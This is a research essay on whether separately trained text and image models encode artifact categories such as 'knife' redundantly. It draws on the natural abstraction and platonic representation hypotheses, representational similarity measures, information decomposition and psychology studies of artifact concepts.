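# Do Image and Text Models Agree on Tools? Cross-Modal Convergence as a Test of Redundant Encoding of Artifact Categories

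## The claim under test and why artifact categories are hard cases

A language model trained only on billions of sentences and an image model trained only on millions of photographs each form an internal encoding of knives, the first from the word and the second from pictures. Each encoding is a list of numbers. The individual numbers mean little, but a researcher can find which other things have lists similar to the one for knives in each model, then check whether they are the same things in both.

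Suppose a language model and an image model both place forks close to knives. They may do so for unrelated reasons: the language model because "knife" and "fork" appear in the same sentences about dinner, and the image model because both objects are thin, shiny and usually lie beside a plate. Or both models may have learned something about what knives are for. If so, scissors should also be fairly close to knives, despite their different shape, and a conductor's baton should be far away, even though it is also long and thin.

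Comparing image and text models tests the idea that a category such as "knife" is more than a habit of English speakers, because it shows up in how the objects look, how people handle them, and what people write about them. Each kind of evidence is a channel, and a category is redundantly encoded when a learner can recover it, at least approximately, from each of several channels alone. Artifact categories, such as "knife", "chair" and "bottle", are classes of things that people make and group at least partly by what the things are for.

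### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The general form of the idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of part of the world that keeps only the information relevant to things far away. For example, an engineer predicting how a tank of gas will affect the machine around it needs the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this sort, and that very different kinds of mind or machine end up with roughly the same ones.

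The 2021 post divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary captures whatever matters at a distance. The second, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of learner arrive at about the same summaries. Comparing text and image models mainly tests convergence. It is a poor test of human-compatibility, because an experimenter who starts from a list of English nouns has already chosen human categories.

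### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines "natural" mathematically for latent variables, quantities that are not directly observed but are included in a model to explain the observations. Here, X₁, …, Xₙ are the observations and Λ is the latent variable.

Mediation holds when the observations are independent of one another given Λ:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ]

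One of their examples is a die of unknown bias. A run of sixes makes another six more likely to someone who does not know the bias. Past rolls do not help someone who knows it predict the next one, because the bias accounts for everything the rolls have in common.

Redundancy holds when each observation is enough to fix Λ by itself, so that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example, since a viewer can recover it from any small patch of the bicycle. Exact cases are rare, and Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow an error ε, which they measure as entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

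H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

If a yes-or-no category is equally likely to apply or not before anyone looks at a photograph, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Photographs reduce it to about 0.08 bits if they leave a viewer 99 percent sure of the answer, but only to about 0.47 bits if they leave the viewer 90 percent sure.

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and chunks that are far apart are independent once it is known. The bias of the die is not a natural latent if the observations are single rolls. The rolls are independent once the bias is known, but one roll reveals almost nothing about it.

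*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, an essay from the same line of research, distinguishes strong redundancy from weak redundancy. Under strong redundancy, any one part gives about as much information about Λ as all the parts together, just as a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in a bucket of still water. Under weak redundancy, any one part can be removed and the rest still give about as much information as the full set. The die meets this weaker condition because 999 rolls give nearly as much information as 1,000.

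The gap between weak and strong redundancy can be wide. A numerical check in the essay uses 24 noisy readings of one hidden quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's own spread. The error is about 0.03 bits for weak redundancy, where one reading is lost, and about 2.1 bits for strong redundancy, where only one reading is available. The usual remedy is to bundle the parts into two or three large chunks. With two bundles of twelve readings, the same calculation gives an error of about half a bit when only one bundle is available.

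The two senses of redundancy are equivalent when there are only two channels, because dropping one leaves exactly one. If a researcher treats all text as one channel and all photographs as the other, a category must be recoverable from text alone and from images alone to be redundant. With a third channel, such as recordings of how hands grip and move objects, the two senses would differ again. A category that a learner could recover from any two of the three channels, but not from any one alone, would be redundant only in the weak sense.

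Mediation is a harder condition for a category like "knife" to meet. If a shop listing has a photograph and a description, and the reader already knows that the object is a knife, a serrated edge in the photograph still makes the word "bread" in the description more likely. The category therefore leaves some of the connection between picture and text unexplained. A variable that explained all of it would have to include the type of knife, and probably the material and the setting. Agreement between a text model and an image model provides evidence about redundancy but little about mediation, so it cannot establish that "knife" is a natural latent in the full sense. This matters because Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee that one agent can translate its latent variables into another's depends on both conditions.

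### Why artifacts are a hard case

Temperature is a good summary of a gas whoever does the measuring. It is less obvious that "knife" is a good summary of anything for a learner that has no use for knives. A table knife and a steel ruler can be made of the same alloy and have much the same outline, and the main difference between them is what somebody made them to do. On the standard definition in philosophy, an artifact is something made intentionally for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries this definition on animals: a spider's web has a purpose and a maker, but one may hesitate to credit the spider with an intention, while a beaver's dam has a better claim. Membership depends on facts about makers and users, and an examination of the steel will not reveal them. (Psychologists disagree about how much weight people themselves give to the maker's intention, the use and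 the shape.)

A learner indifferent to cutting food or sitting down might therefore never form the categories. Wentworth accepts a version of this point in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he agrees that an alien who observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, since indifference has much the same effect as a lack of data. This should be even more true of chairs, because many creatures could use timber, but chairs are of interest mainly to creatures whose bodies bend in the middle.

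Another participant in that discussion suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a human concept is likely to be natural if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, and unlikely to be if it depends on the evolutionary or cultural history of the people who use it. By this rule, "tree" is probably natural and "justice" probably isn't. Artifact categories seem to fall between the two, which is partly why they are informative.

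Even humans can form different concepts of the same things when their purposes and methods differ. The same discussion includes the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third "reference" island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge in an emergency, although it was sometimes imaginary, and the navigators had great difficulty with bird's-eye maps. The two groups thought about navigation differently even though they knew the same sea and sky. Text and image models are further from a cook's point of view than these groups were from each other's, because they are trained to predict words or tell pictures apart, and neither task requires cutting bread.

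Wentworth's answer is that values affect which abstractions a mind learns, but not which ones are available to learn. He expects the available set to be roughly discrete, so a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but it won't have a slightly different concept instead. A critic in the discussion doubted this, arguing that small changes in a learner's values, senses or training should shift its concepts slightly. Wentworth replied with an analogy to clustering, the automatic sorting of data points into groups. Different clustering methods draw slightly different boundaries, but they settle on one of a few groupings, not on arbitrary points in a continuous range between them. How well this applies to artifacts depends on the category. Few objects fall between a bottle and a chair, but many fall between a chair and a stool or a cup and a mug, and the critic's worry seems right for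 those categories.

Another reply applies to artifacts in particular. One participant suggested, and Wentworth agreed, that a concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because an observer then needs it to predict things far away. Knives illustrate this. People want to cut things, so they make objects with an edge and a handle, and factories produce these by the million in a limited range of shapes. People keep them in kitchens, sell them under one name, hold them by the same end and tell children not to touch them. A learner that only has to predict the next photograph or sentence gains from tracking which objects are knives, because knowing that an object is a knife helps to predict its shape, its surroundings and the verbs in the sentence. The learner can use these regularities without sharing the human purposes that caused them.

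Brown argues in *Why things look the way they do* (2025) that human surroundings now consist mainly of "reified concepts", ideas that people have turned into objects, such as chairs. These objects have flat, even surfaces, geometric shapes and few colours, which makes them easy to identify and to tell apart. If Brown is right, manufacturers have already made some artifact categories visually distinct, so these could be easier to learn from photographs than many natural ones.

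It is still unclear how much information about an artifact's purpose each channel contains. Photographs show its design, film and signs of wear show how it is used, and text records what people say about it. A still photograph of a corkscrew, for example, shows a metal spiral and a handle but very little about wine.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Machine learning researchers arrived at a related claim by observing trained networks, and stating it requires a few definitions. A representation is a function f that assigns a vector, a list of n numbers, to each input. The vector is also called a representation, or an embedding. The inner product of two vectors, ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, measures how similarly the model represents the two inputs. The similarities for all pairs of inputs form a table called the kernel, and the alignment of two models is the degree to which their kernels match.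 Alignment in this sense is unrelated to human values. The two models' vectors can differ in length, and their individual numbers need not correspond. The comparison does require a set of paired items, such as photographs with their captions, so that the two tables have the same rows and columns.

A modality is a type of data, such as text, images or sound. A unimodal model learns from one modality, while a multimodal model learns from several, as GPT-4V and Gemini do with text and images. CLIP, a widely used image model, also counts as multimodal here, even when it is given only pictures, because it was trained on pictures together with their captions. If a multimodal model represents the word "knife" and a photograph of a knife in similar ways, that is probably because its training linked them.

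Experiments on people have the same problem. Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), mentioned in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, showed volunteers the written names of tools and dwellings and, separately, line drawings of the same things. A classifier trained on brain activity evoked by the drawings could tell tools from dwellings in activity evoked by the words, and vice versa. For 8 of the 12 participants, a classifier trained only on the other volunteers' responses to words also reliably sorted that participant's responses to drawings. But every volunteer had spent a lifetime both seeing hammers and talking about them. The result shows that words and pictures evoke related activity in people with both kinds of experience, but researchers need unimodal learners to test whether either kind would have been enough alone.

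*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality, and that they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. The paper treats images X and text Y as projections of an underlying world Z. On this account, image and text models come to resemble each other because both come to resemble Z, and the resemblance grows as models get larger and their data and tasks become more varied. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work among their evidence that separate networks converge on common internal representations.

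Huh and colleagues' hypothesis requires more of each channel than redundant encoding does. Their mathematical argument holds strictly only if each channel preserves all the information in the world, so that an observer could in principle reconstruct the event from either the picture or the sentence. They acknowledge that real channels fall short of this. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they suggest a weaker version, in which the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model limit alignment. Redundant encoding requires only that text and photographs each carry enough information to pick out the knives, even if they differ in almost everything else they carry. The limit set by shared information still matters for artifacts, because if photographs carry little information about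 purpose, even excellent models can agree about purpose only a little.

### The test and its two main difficulties

The test gives a text-only model the names of many artifacts and an image-only model photographs of them, then checks whether the two models arrange the categories similarly, including when an artifact's appearance is a poor guide to its purpose.

One difficulty is that image and text models can learn from data with the same human sources, even when they share no modality, because people wrote the text and took the photographs, often publishing the two together. A participant in the 2021 discussion described an extreme case, in which training a system to predict the English captions under pictures encourages it to divide up the pictures by English concepts.

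The other difficulty is that things made for the same job tend to look alike. Blades are thin because thin edges cut, and seats are flat because people sit on them. An image model could therefore group knives by outline alone and still match a language model that groups them by use.

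## What redundant encoding predicts about separately trained models

Text and photographs can each carry enough information to pick out the knives without a text model and an image model placing knives among the same neighbours. Whether the models agree also depends on what they learn from their data. Huh and colleagues argue that models will agree in an idealised world, and the prediction is weakest where real artifacts don't fit their assumptions.

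### The argument when channels lose nothing

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of separate events, z₁, z₂, …, z_T. Each channel has an observation function that turns events into photographs, sentences or some other measurement. They assume that the same event always produces the same measurement and that two different events never do, so the function loses no information.

A learner with access to one channel then trains by contrast. It receives pairs of observations, some from events close together in time and others from random points in the sequence. It assigns each observation a vector and has to tell the nearby pairs from the random ones using only the inner product of the two vectors. The best score for a pair is its pointwise mutual information (PMI), plus a constant:

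PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the share of nearby pairs that consist of a and b, while P(a) and P(b) are each event's share of all events. Suppose slicing bread and wiping a chopping board each make up 1 percent of events. If they occurred independently, they would make up 0.01 percent of nearby pairs. If they make up 0.2 percent instead, they occur together 20 times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

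The last step only relabels the events. Each event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, so two photographs occur close together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two sentences. PMI is therefore the same in every channel. With f_X for the image model and f_Y for the text model:

⟨f_X(xₐ), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(zₐ, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(yₐ), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

The two models end up with the same table of similarities, apart from the constants c_X and c_Y, although they have no input in common. (Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this one can, provided that each event recurs near itself often enough compared with chance.)

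They also tested the idea on colours by counting how often pairs of pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and separately taking language models' embeddings of 20 colour words. Both sources gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled the arrangement in human perception.

An object's purpose is less visible than its colour, but it affects which other objects appear nearby. Knives turn up near bread and chopping boards because people cut bread on boards. A high PMI between two objects doesn't mean they are the same kind of thing, since bread isn't a cutting tool. Scissors and knives may seldom appear together, but both appear near things that people have cut. An image model could in principle learn something about purpose from these surroundings, even where an object's outline reveals little.

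Real data differ from the idealised world in several ways. The argument assumes that both channels record the same sequence of events, but people write about some things much more often than they photograph them. This alone would make PMI differ between the channels, even if every sentence and photograph were complete. Language models also usually learn by predicting the next word rather than by contrasting pairs, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive learners pick up co-occurrence too. The assumption that observations lose no information fails most plainly.

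### The information cap

Huh and colleagues' weaker version of the hypothesis, in which shared information and model capacity limit alignment, covers channels that do lose information. By shared information they mean mutual information, which is how much one input reduces uncertainty about the other. Part of the limit follows from a standard theorem. Processing an input cannot add information about something outside it, so

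I(f_X(X); f_Y(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

for any two models that process their inputs separately. But alignment scores don't measure mutual information. If photographs and text share a single yes-or-no fact, and both models keep that fact and discard everything else, their similarity tables match perfectly. The cap on alignment is therefore a reasonable expectation for models that keep much of the detail in their own channel, and it is not a strict limit on the score.

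Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths, and found that longer captions gave higher alignment between language and image models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a larger study of cross-modal convergence, likewise concludes that the terse captions in earlier work limited measured alignment. Neither study separates the effect of describing an object's purpose from the effect of adding other details. A longer caption for a photograph of a knife might raise alignment by describing the blade's curve and the handle's colour, without mentioning cutting.

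### A worked example: "made for cutting"

Let F be the property "made for cutting", and suppose it is true of half the objects in a collection. A blind guesser starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about F. Suppose text reveals F with 5 percent error and images reveal it with 20 percent error, and mistakes are equally likely in either direction. A channel with error rate e carries this much information about F:

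I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

Reading the text removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.29, while looking at the images removes about 0.28 bits and leaves 0.72.

The error ε in Wentworth and Lorell's definition of approximate redundancy has to cover every channel, so the weaker channel sets it. Here that channel is an image classifier that is right four times in five, which leaves 0.72 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about F. F is therefore redundant only in a loose sense. To bring ε down to 0.1 bits, both channels would need error rates of about 1.3 percent or less.

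The value of ε also means little without the initial uncertainty. If only 5 percent of the objects were for cutting, the initial uncertainty would be 0.29 bits, so a channel with no information would satisfy the definition at ε = 0.3. A researcher can avoid this by balancing the collection or by reporting the share of the initial uncertainty that each channel removes.

If the mistakes in the text and image channels are independent given F, the channels' answers match for 77 percent of objects, and one answer carries about 0.22 bits of information about the other. If nothing else connects the channels, the text model and the image model can't share more information than this, however good they are.

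But the mistakes may not be independent. A palette knife is called a knife and looks like one, yet painters use it mainly to mix and spread paint, so it could mislead both classifiers. If every object that misleads the text classifier also misleads the image classifier, their answers match for 85 percent of objects and share about 0.39 bits of information. The extra agreement comes entirely from shared mistakes, because each channel still carries the same amount of information about F as before.

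### Why alignment and recoverability can come apart

Suppose an image model and a text model both encode only whether an object is long or round. Each model gives a table knife and a ruler one vector, and a pizza wheel and a coaster another. The models' tables of pairwise similarities match exactly, but neither model carries any information about cutting, which is what the knife and the pizza wheel are for.

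In a larger collection, shape and purpose would probably be correlated. If 80 percent of cutting tools are long and 80 percent of other objects are not, then shape predicts F with 20 percent error. Both models would carry 0.28 bits about F, as images do in the worked example, without encoding anything about purpose beyond what shape implies. To find out whether a model encodes more, a researcher has to compare objects of the same shape, such as the knife and the ruler.

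Two models can also both encode F perfectly and still have a low similarity score. Suppose each model has two coordinates, one with 95 percent of the variance (the spread of the vectors) and one with 5 percent. The large coordinate tracks background brightness in the image model and the formality of the prose in the text model, which are unrelated. The small coordinate records F perfectly in both. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen representations, would recover F from either model without error. Yet the two models' centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for the match between two similarity tables, would be only about 0.003.

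Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that CKA equals the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two systems over a wide range of possible targets. F is only one of these targets, so differences on the others can outweigh its contribution to the average. The same framework lets a researcher measure agreement on a single target, such as F.

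Something like the two-coordinate case occurs in real networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that requires a more complex rule. The network classified both perfectly on new data, but the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

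They then compared this network with others using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' lists of pairwise distances. The network looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy property and very different from networks trained only on the hard one, even though it computed both. Networks trained only on the hard property did not look especially similar even to one another. One cause is that networks can represent a complex property in more ways. Another is the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the researchers taught the hard property first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, adds that how common a property is in the data also matters.

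It is probably easy for an image model to encode a tool's outline and hard to encode its purpose. If so, alignment scores will mostly reflect outline, and two models that both encode purpose could still have a low alignment score.

The test therefore needs two measurements. One is how well a researcher can recover the category from each channel alone, which bears directly on redundant encoding. The other is how closely the models' similarity structures agree, which bears on the stronger claim that learners organise the world in the same way. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

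### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a third thing into three kinds of information. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the two together. For example, suppose a photograph shows two unfamiliar tools, one red and one blue, and the caption is "The one on the left is for cutting." A reader needs both the photograph and the caption to tell whether the red tool is for cutting.

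For text T, images M and the property F, the parts add up as follows:

I(F; T) = redundant + unique to text

I(F; M) = redundant + unique to images

I(F; T, M) = redundant + unique to text + unique to images + synergistic

These three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition. Williams and Beer's own measure has a known flaw. It can count information from two sources as redundant because the amounts are equal, even when the information is about different things. Suppose a researcher wants to know an object's material and its purpose, which are unrelated. If photographs reveal only the material, text reveals only the purpose, and each is worth 1 bit, the measure counts 1 bit as redundant.

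Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, proposed a measure that gives zero in this case. Under their definition, a source has unique information about F if it is more useful than the other source for some decision with some set of rewards. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) defines redundant information in a related way, as the most information one can have about F without outperforming any single source on any decision.

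In the cutting example, these definitions all give the same answer. If someone flipped one in six of the text classifier's answers at random, its error rate would rise from 5 percent to exactly 20 percent. Images are therefore equivalent to a noisier version of the text as far as F is concerned, and have no unique information about it. With independent mistakes, the full decomposition is:

| Information about "made for cutting" | Bits |
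|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.278 |
| Unique to text | 0.436 |
| Unique to images | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.056 |
| Total from text and images together | 0.770 |

The small synergistic part arises because comparing the two answers shows how confident to be. When they match, they are wrong only about 1 percent of the time. When they differ, the text answer is still more reliable, but it is wrong about 17 percent of the time.

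In Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, the redundant and unique parts depend only on how each channel separately relates to F. A researcher can therefore estimate them from text about some objects and photographs of others, provided that both samples represent the same population. Synergy also depends on which text is paired with which photograph. If the text and image classifiers made their mistakes on the same objects, as with the palette knife, synergy would fall from 0.056 to about 0.012 bits and the other parts would stay the same.

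An older measure adds the information each source provides on its own and subtracts the information they provide together. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, point out that the result is redundancy minus synergy, so it can be zero even when both are large. They developed ways to estimate redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each source in large datasets of text, images and sound.

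### How the balance affects alignment

If redundancy drives alignment, models should align less as more of the relevant information becomes unique to one modality. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial data in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. Each label depended on eight yes-or-no features, and the researchers varied how many were present in both modalities and how many in only one. They also passed the second modality through a network that scrambled its form without removing information, much as a sentence and a photograph can carry the same fact in different forms. They then trained a separate encoder on each modality and measured alignment with CKA.

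The highest alignment between any pair of encoders fell as the number of unique features rose. Deeper encoders could make up for scrambling when the modalities shared most of the relevant features, but depth helped much less when most features were unique. This supports the idea of an information cap, since even a model large enough to undo a difference in form cannot recover a fact missing from its input.

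Alignment predicted performance well only when redundancy was high. With fully shared features, the encoders that aligned best also tended to classify best. As unique features replaced shared ones, the typical correlation between alignment and performance fell towards zero, and with more than three unique features it was sometimes negative. Deeper encoders performed better at every level of redundancy.

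The researchers looked for the same pattern in large language and image models, using Wikipedia images with their captions. They deleted some characters in the captions and replaced some pixels in the images with noise. Alignment fell as the damage increased. At 5 percent damage, better language models aligned more closely with the image models, but at 25 percent this relationship had disappeared. These results are harder to interpret than those from the artificial data. Deleting characters removes shared information, but it also produces a kind of text that is rare in the language model's training data, which could itself disrupt the model's representations.

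Existing datasets also differ in how much task-relevant information their inputs share. An image of a digit and a recording of someone saying it each contain almost everything needed to identify the digit. On that task, the correlation between alignment and performance was 0.94 for the image models and 0.97 for the audio models. In four video datasets on emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, where words, faces and voices contribute different information, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53.

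*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) describes experiments that change alignment directly by training encoders with an extra penalty for differing from each other. On artificial data with high redundancy, a stronger penalty improved each encoder's accuracy up to a plateau. When most of the relevant information was unique, a stronger penalty steadily lowered the accuracy of both encoders.

So low overall alignment on artifacts doesn't necessarily mean that the models are poor. A good image model should keep the grain of a wooden handle and the angle of the light, which most text omits. The experiments are less informative about whether categories such as "knife" would emerge without human guidance, because both encoders trained on Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' artificial data learned from the same labels, which gave them a common target.

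### What should be shared and what should stay specific

None of this specifies which parts of two models' representations should match. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that data have a hidden hierarchy, with abstract upper levels shared across languages or modalities and lower levels specific to each.

They tested the theory on artificial languages. A sentence begins as a single abstract symbol, which a rule replaces with two more specific symbols. Further rules replace each of those with two more, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 symbols. Two languages can share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and vocabulary for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation then have the same upper structure but no surface symbols in common.

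The best way to predict the next symbol is to infer the abstract structure from the symbols so far, then use that structure to make the prediction. The representations of a sentence and its translation should therefore have low similarity in a network's early layers, the highest similarity in the middle and low similarity again near the output. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks, including pairs of networks that had each learned only one of the languages. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels, but it was never complete, because predicting the next symbol also requires surface details.

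The theory also explains why better models align more closely. Networks learn the rules of these languages from the bottom up, so a network trained on too little data never reaches the levels that the languages share.

For artifacts, the lower levels would include spelling and word order in text, and texture, lighting and camera angle in photographs. The upper levels would include the kind of object, its setting and perhaps its purpose. Agreement should then be strongest in the middle layers of capable models, and models should differ on surface details even if redundant encoding is true.

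Similar neighbourhoods also don't imply a common code. Doshi and colleagues trained a probe to read an abstract property from a network's representations of one language, then applied it unchanged to the same network's representations of another. The probe worked on the second language only if the network's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. Without mixed sentences, more data made the neighbourhoods similar but did not make the probe transfer. Each model needs its own probe, because we should not expect a probe for "made for cutting" that works on a text model to work on a separately trained image model. Its failure there would not count against redundant encoding.

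The evidence so far comes from artificial and natural languages, and the extension to images is a suggestion. Doshi and colleagues also leave for future work the training methods, common for images, that teach a model to give related inputs similar representations. More importantly, the theory assumes that the upper levels are shared. It predicts what follows if "made for cutting" is part of the structure common to text and photographs, but the test has to determine whether it is.

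### What a jointly trained model can add

A model trained on text and images together is a useful comparison. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's image encoder aligned more closely with language models than image encoders trained without captions did. The difference gives a rough idea of how much agreement paired training can add, although the models also differ in other ways.

A joint model can also reveal synergy, which is information that images and text provide only in combination. If a model given both a photograph and its description identifies cutting tools more accurately than the best models given either one, the gain may come from synergy or from information unique to each channel. In the cutting example, images have no unique information, so the gain from 0.714 to 0.770 bits is all synergy. Separate probes could not have detected it, because synergy depends on which photograph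 goes with which text.

However, a joint model's success does not establish redundancy, because a model that receives both inputs may rely on only one of them. The training objective doesn't establish it either. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, describes a method that, under certain assumptions, preserves redundant, unique and synergistic information together. A property found in such a model's representation could therefore come from any of the three kinds of information.

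CLIP's training on captions affects how it encodes a photograph, even when it receives no text. If a probe on its image encoder correctly classifies a photographed corkscrew as a tool for opening wine, the photograph must contain enough information to identify the object. But CLIP may have learned from captions that objects with this shape are associated with wine, and which visual details distinguish them from drill bits.

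## Choosing artifact categories, pictures and words

A researcher who wants to know whether text and image models agree about knives has to decide what counts as a knife. A scalpel, a palette knife and a child's plastic knife each resemble a table knife in a different way. The choice of pictures and words therefore depends on what makes objects members of the same artifact category, which psychologists and philosophers disagree about.

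### What holds an artifact category together

The simplest view is that an artifact's function determines its category. A chair is for sitting on, whatever it looks like. In an experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, people who read about an object that looked like an umbrella but was made as a lampshade tended to classify it as a lampshade. Kelemen and Carey (2007) call this way of thinking the design stance. They argue that adults assume a designer created an artifact to fulfil some function, and that this intended function determines the object's surface properties, its possible uses and its kind. If adults are right about the surface properties, an object's appearance is partly an effect of its purpose, and photographs should contain some evidence of it.

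Bloom (1996), in *Intention, history, and artifact concepts*, treated a different intention as central, the intention to make a member of a particular kind. Something is a chair if its maker meant to make a chair and more or less succeeded. Its shape and use are evidence of that intention, but they don't define the category. A chair built for a museum display is still a chair even if nobody is ever allowed to sit on it.

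The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophical accounts that bring in other features. Crawford Elder holds that artifact kinds, such as floor lamps, are "copied kinds", in which a shape, a function and a usual location go together because people keep copying things that work. This is close to redundant encoding, since each feature is a clue to the others. Amie Thomasson adds norms about how people should treat a thing. Sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people rinse the sponge and throw the paper towel away.

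Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether function could define an artifact category. They first collected descriptions of what common artifacts are for, and checked that other people could name the artifact from the description. Forty participants then read about objects that had the normal function of one of 12 categories, with either normal or unusual physical features. The unusual sweater was made of rubber, had buckles across the back and ended in gloves, but people wore it over a shirt for warmth. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each object belonged to the category, with 4 meaning "can't decide". Normal objects averaged 6.58 and unusual ones 4.35. Five of the 12 unusual objects scored below 4, so having the normal function was not always enough for an object to be judged a member of the category.

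A second experiment kept the normal appearance and changed the function. One object had a boat's wedge shape, sail, anchor and wooden sides, but it collected samples of marine life automatically, and people were never allowed on board. Objects like this one, which could not serve the normal function, had an average rating of 4.14, and 7 of the 12 were rated above the midpoint.

Function still mattered a good deal in these experiments. Ruling out the normal function lowered the average rating by 2.40 points, and replacing the normal appearance lowered it by 2.23. An average of 4.14 also means people were close to undecided. Malt and Johnson considered the objection that they had defined the functions too narrowly, but argued that a broader function for boats, such as carrying things over water, would include rafts and life preservers. Bloom's account fits the results more easily, because a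 sail and an anchor suggest that somebody intended to build a boat.

Malt and Johnson published a fuller version of this work in 1992. Sloman and Malt (2003), in *Artifacts Are Not Ascribed Essences, Nor Are They Treated as Belonging to Kinds*, went further and argued that no hidden core feature, including the maker's intention, explains how people classify artifacts. People group objects differently depending on whether they are naming them, judging their similarity or deciding what to do with them.

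Researchers can compare models without settling this dispute, but the dispute means they can't treat the label "knife" as a measure of purpose. They need to record separately what people call an object, what its maker intended it for, what it looks like and how people use it.

### Names and similarity are separate targets

The clearest evidence that people can name objects differently but judge their similarity alike comes from household containers. In *Knowing versus Naming* (Malt, Sloman and colleagues, 1999), speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 ordinary containers and sorted them by similarity. The three groups named the containers quite differently. Mandarin speakers gave most of them a single name, whereas English speakers divided most of them among "bottle", "jar" and "container". Yet the three groups judged the containers' similarity in much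 the same way.

Even within English, the membership of artifact categories is unsettled. In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) had online workers sort 1,854 kinds of object into broader categories, and compared the result with WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words by meaning. The workers' bird category and WordNet's each had 27 members, 26 of them shared. For tools, the workers' category had 51 members and WordNet's had 50, but only 25 were shared. For kitchen tools, the workers' category had 27 members and WordNet's had 17, with 7 shared.

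Agreement on names and agreement on similarity therefore need separate tests. A researcher can test agreement on names by checking whether an image model's representations separate the objects English speakers call bottles from those they call jars. If they don't, the reason might only be that the model hasn't learned an English naming convention. Testing agreement on similarity involves comparing which objects are close together in each model's representations, without giving English naming boundaries any special status.

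The similarity test needs a separate description of each container. If the text model receives only the word "bottle", it assigns the same vector to a perfume bottle, a wine bottle and a baby's bottle, so the text vectors have no differences to compare with those between the photographs. Repeating the test with text models trained on Spanish or Mandarin would help show whether the agreement depends on English names.

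Both models can be compared with human similarity judgments. Hebart, Contier and colleagues collected 4.70 million of these for photographs of the objects in THINGS. Judgments of words are scarcer. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of all 2,211 pairs of 67 object names, but from only eight people.

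### What the standard materials record about use

THINGS is the usual source of pictures. It contains 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 for each of its 1,854 object concepts. About two-thirds of the concepts are artificial. Hebart and colleagues started from a list of roughly 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness, kept the concrete nouns that a photograph could show, and merged synonyms, which left 3,228 candidates. The team then showed one photograph of each candidate to at least ten people and asked them to name the object.

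That last step removed 1,374 concepts. People gave 706 of them a more general name, such as "bird" for a blue jay, and named another 630 inconsistently. The rule was lenient, but it still favours categories that people can recognise from a photograph and that have an agreed English name. A test of redundant encoding on THINGS therefore starts with categories that have passed a rough version of the test with human viewers. Good results on them may not extend to artifacts that are hard to name on sight, such as the parts of a loom.

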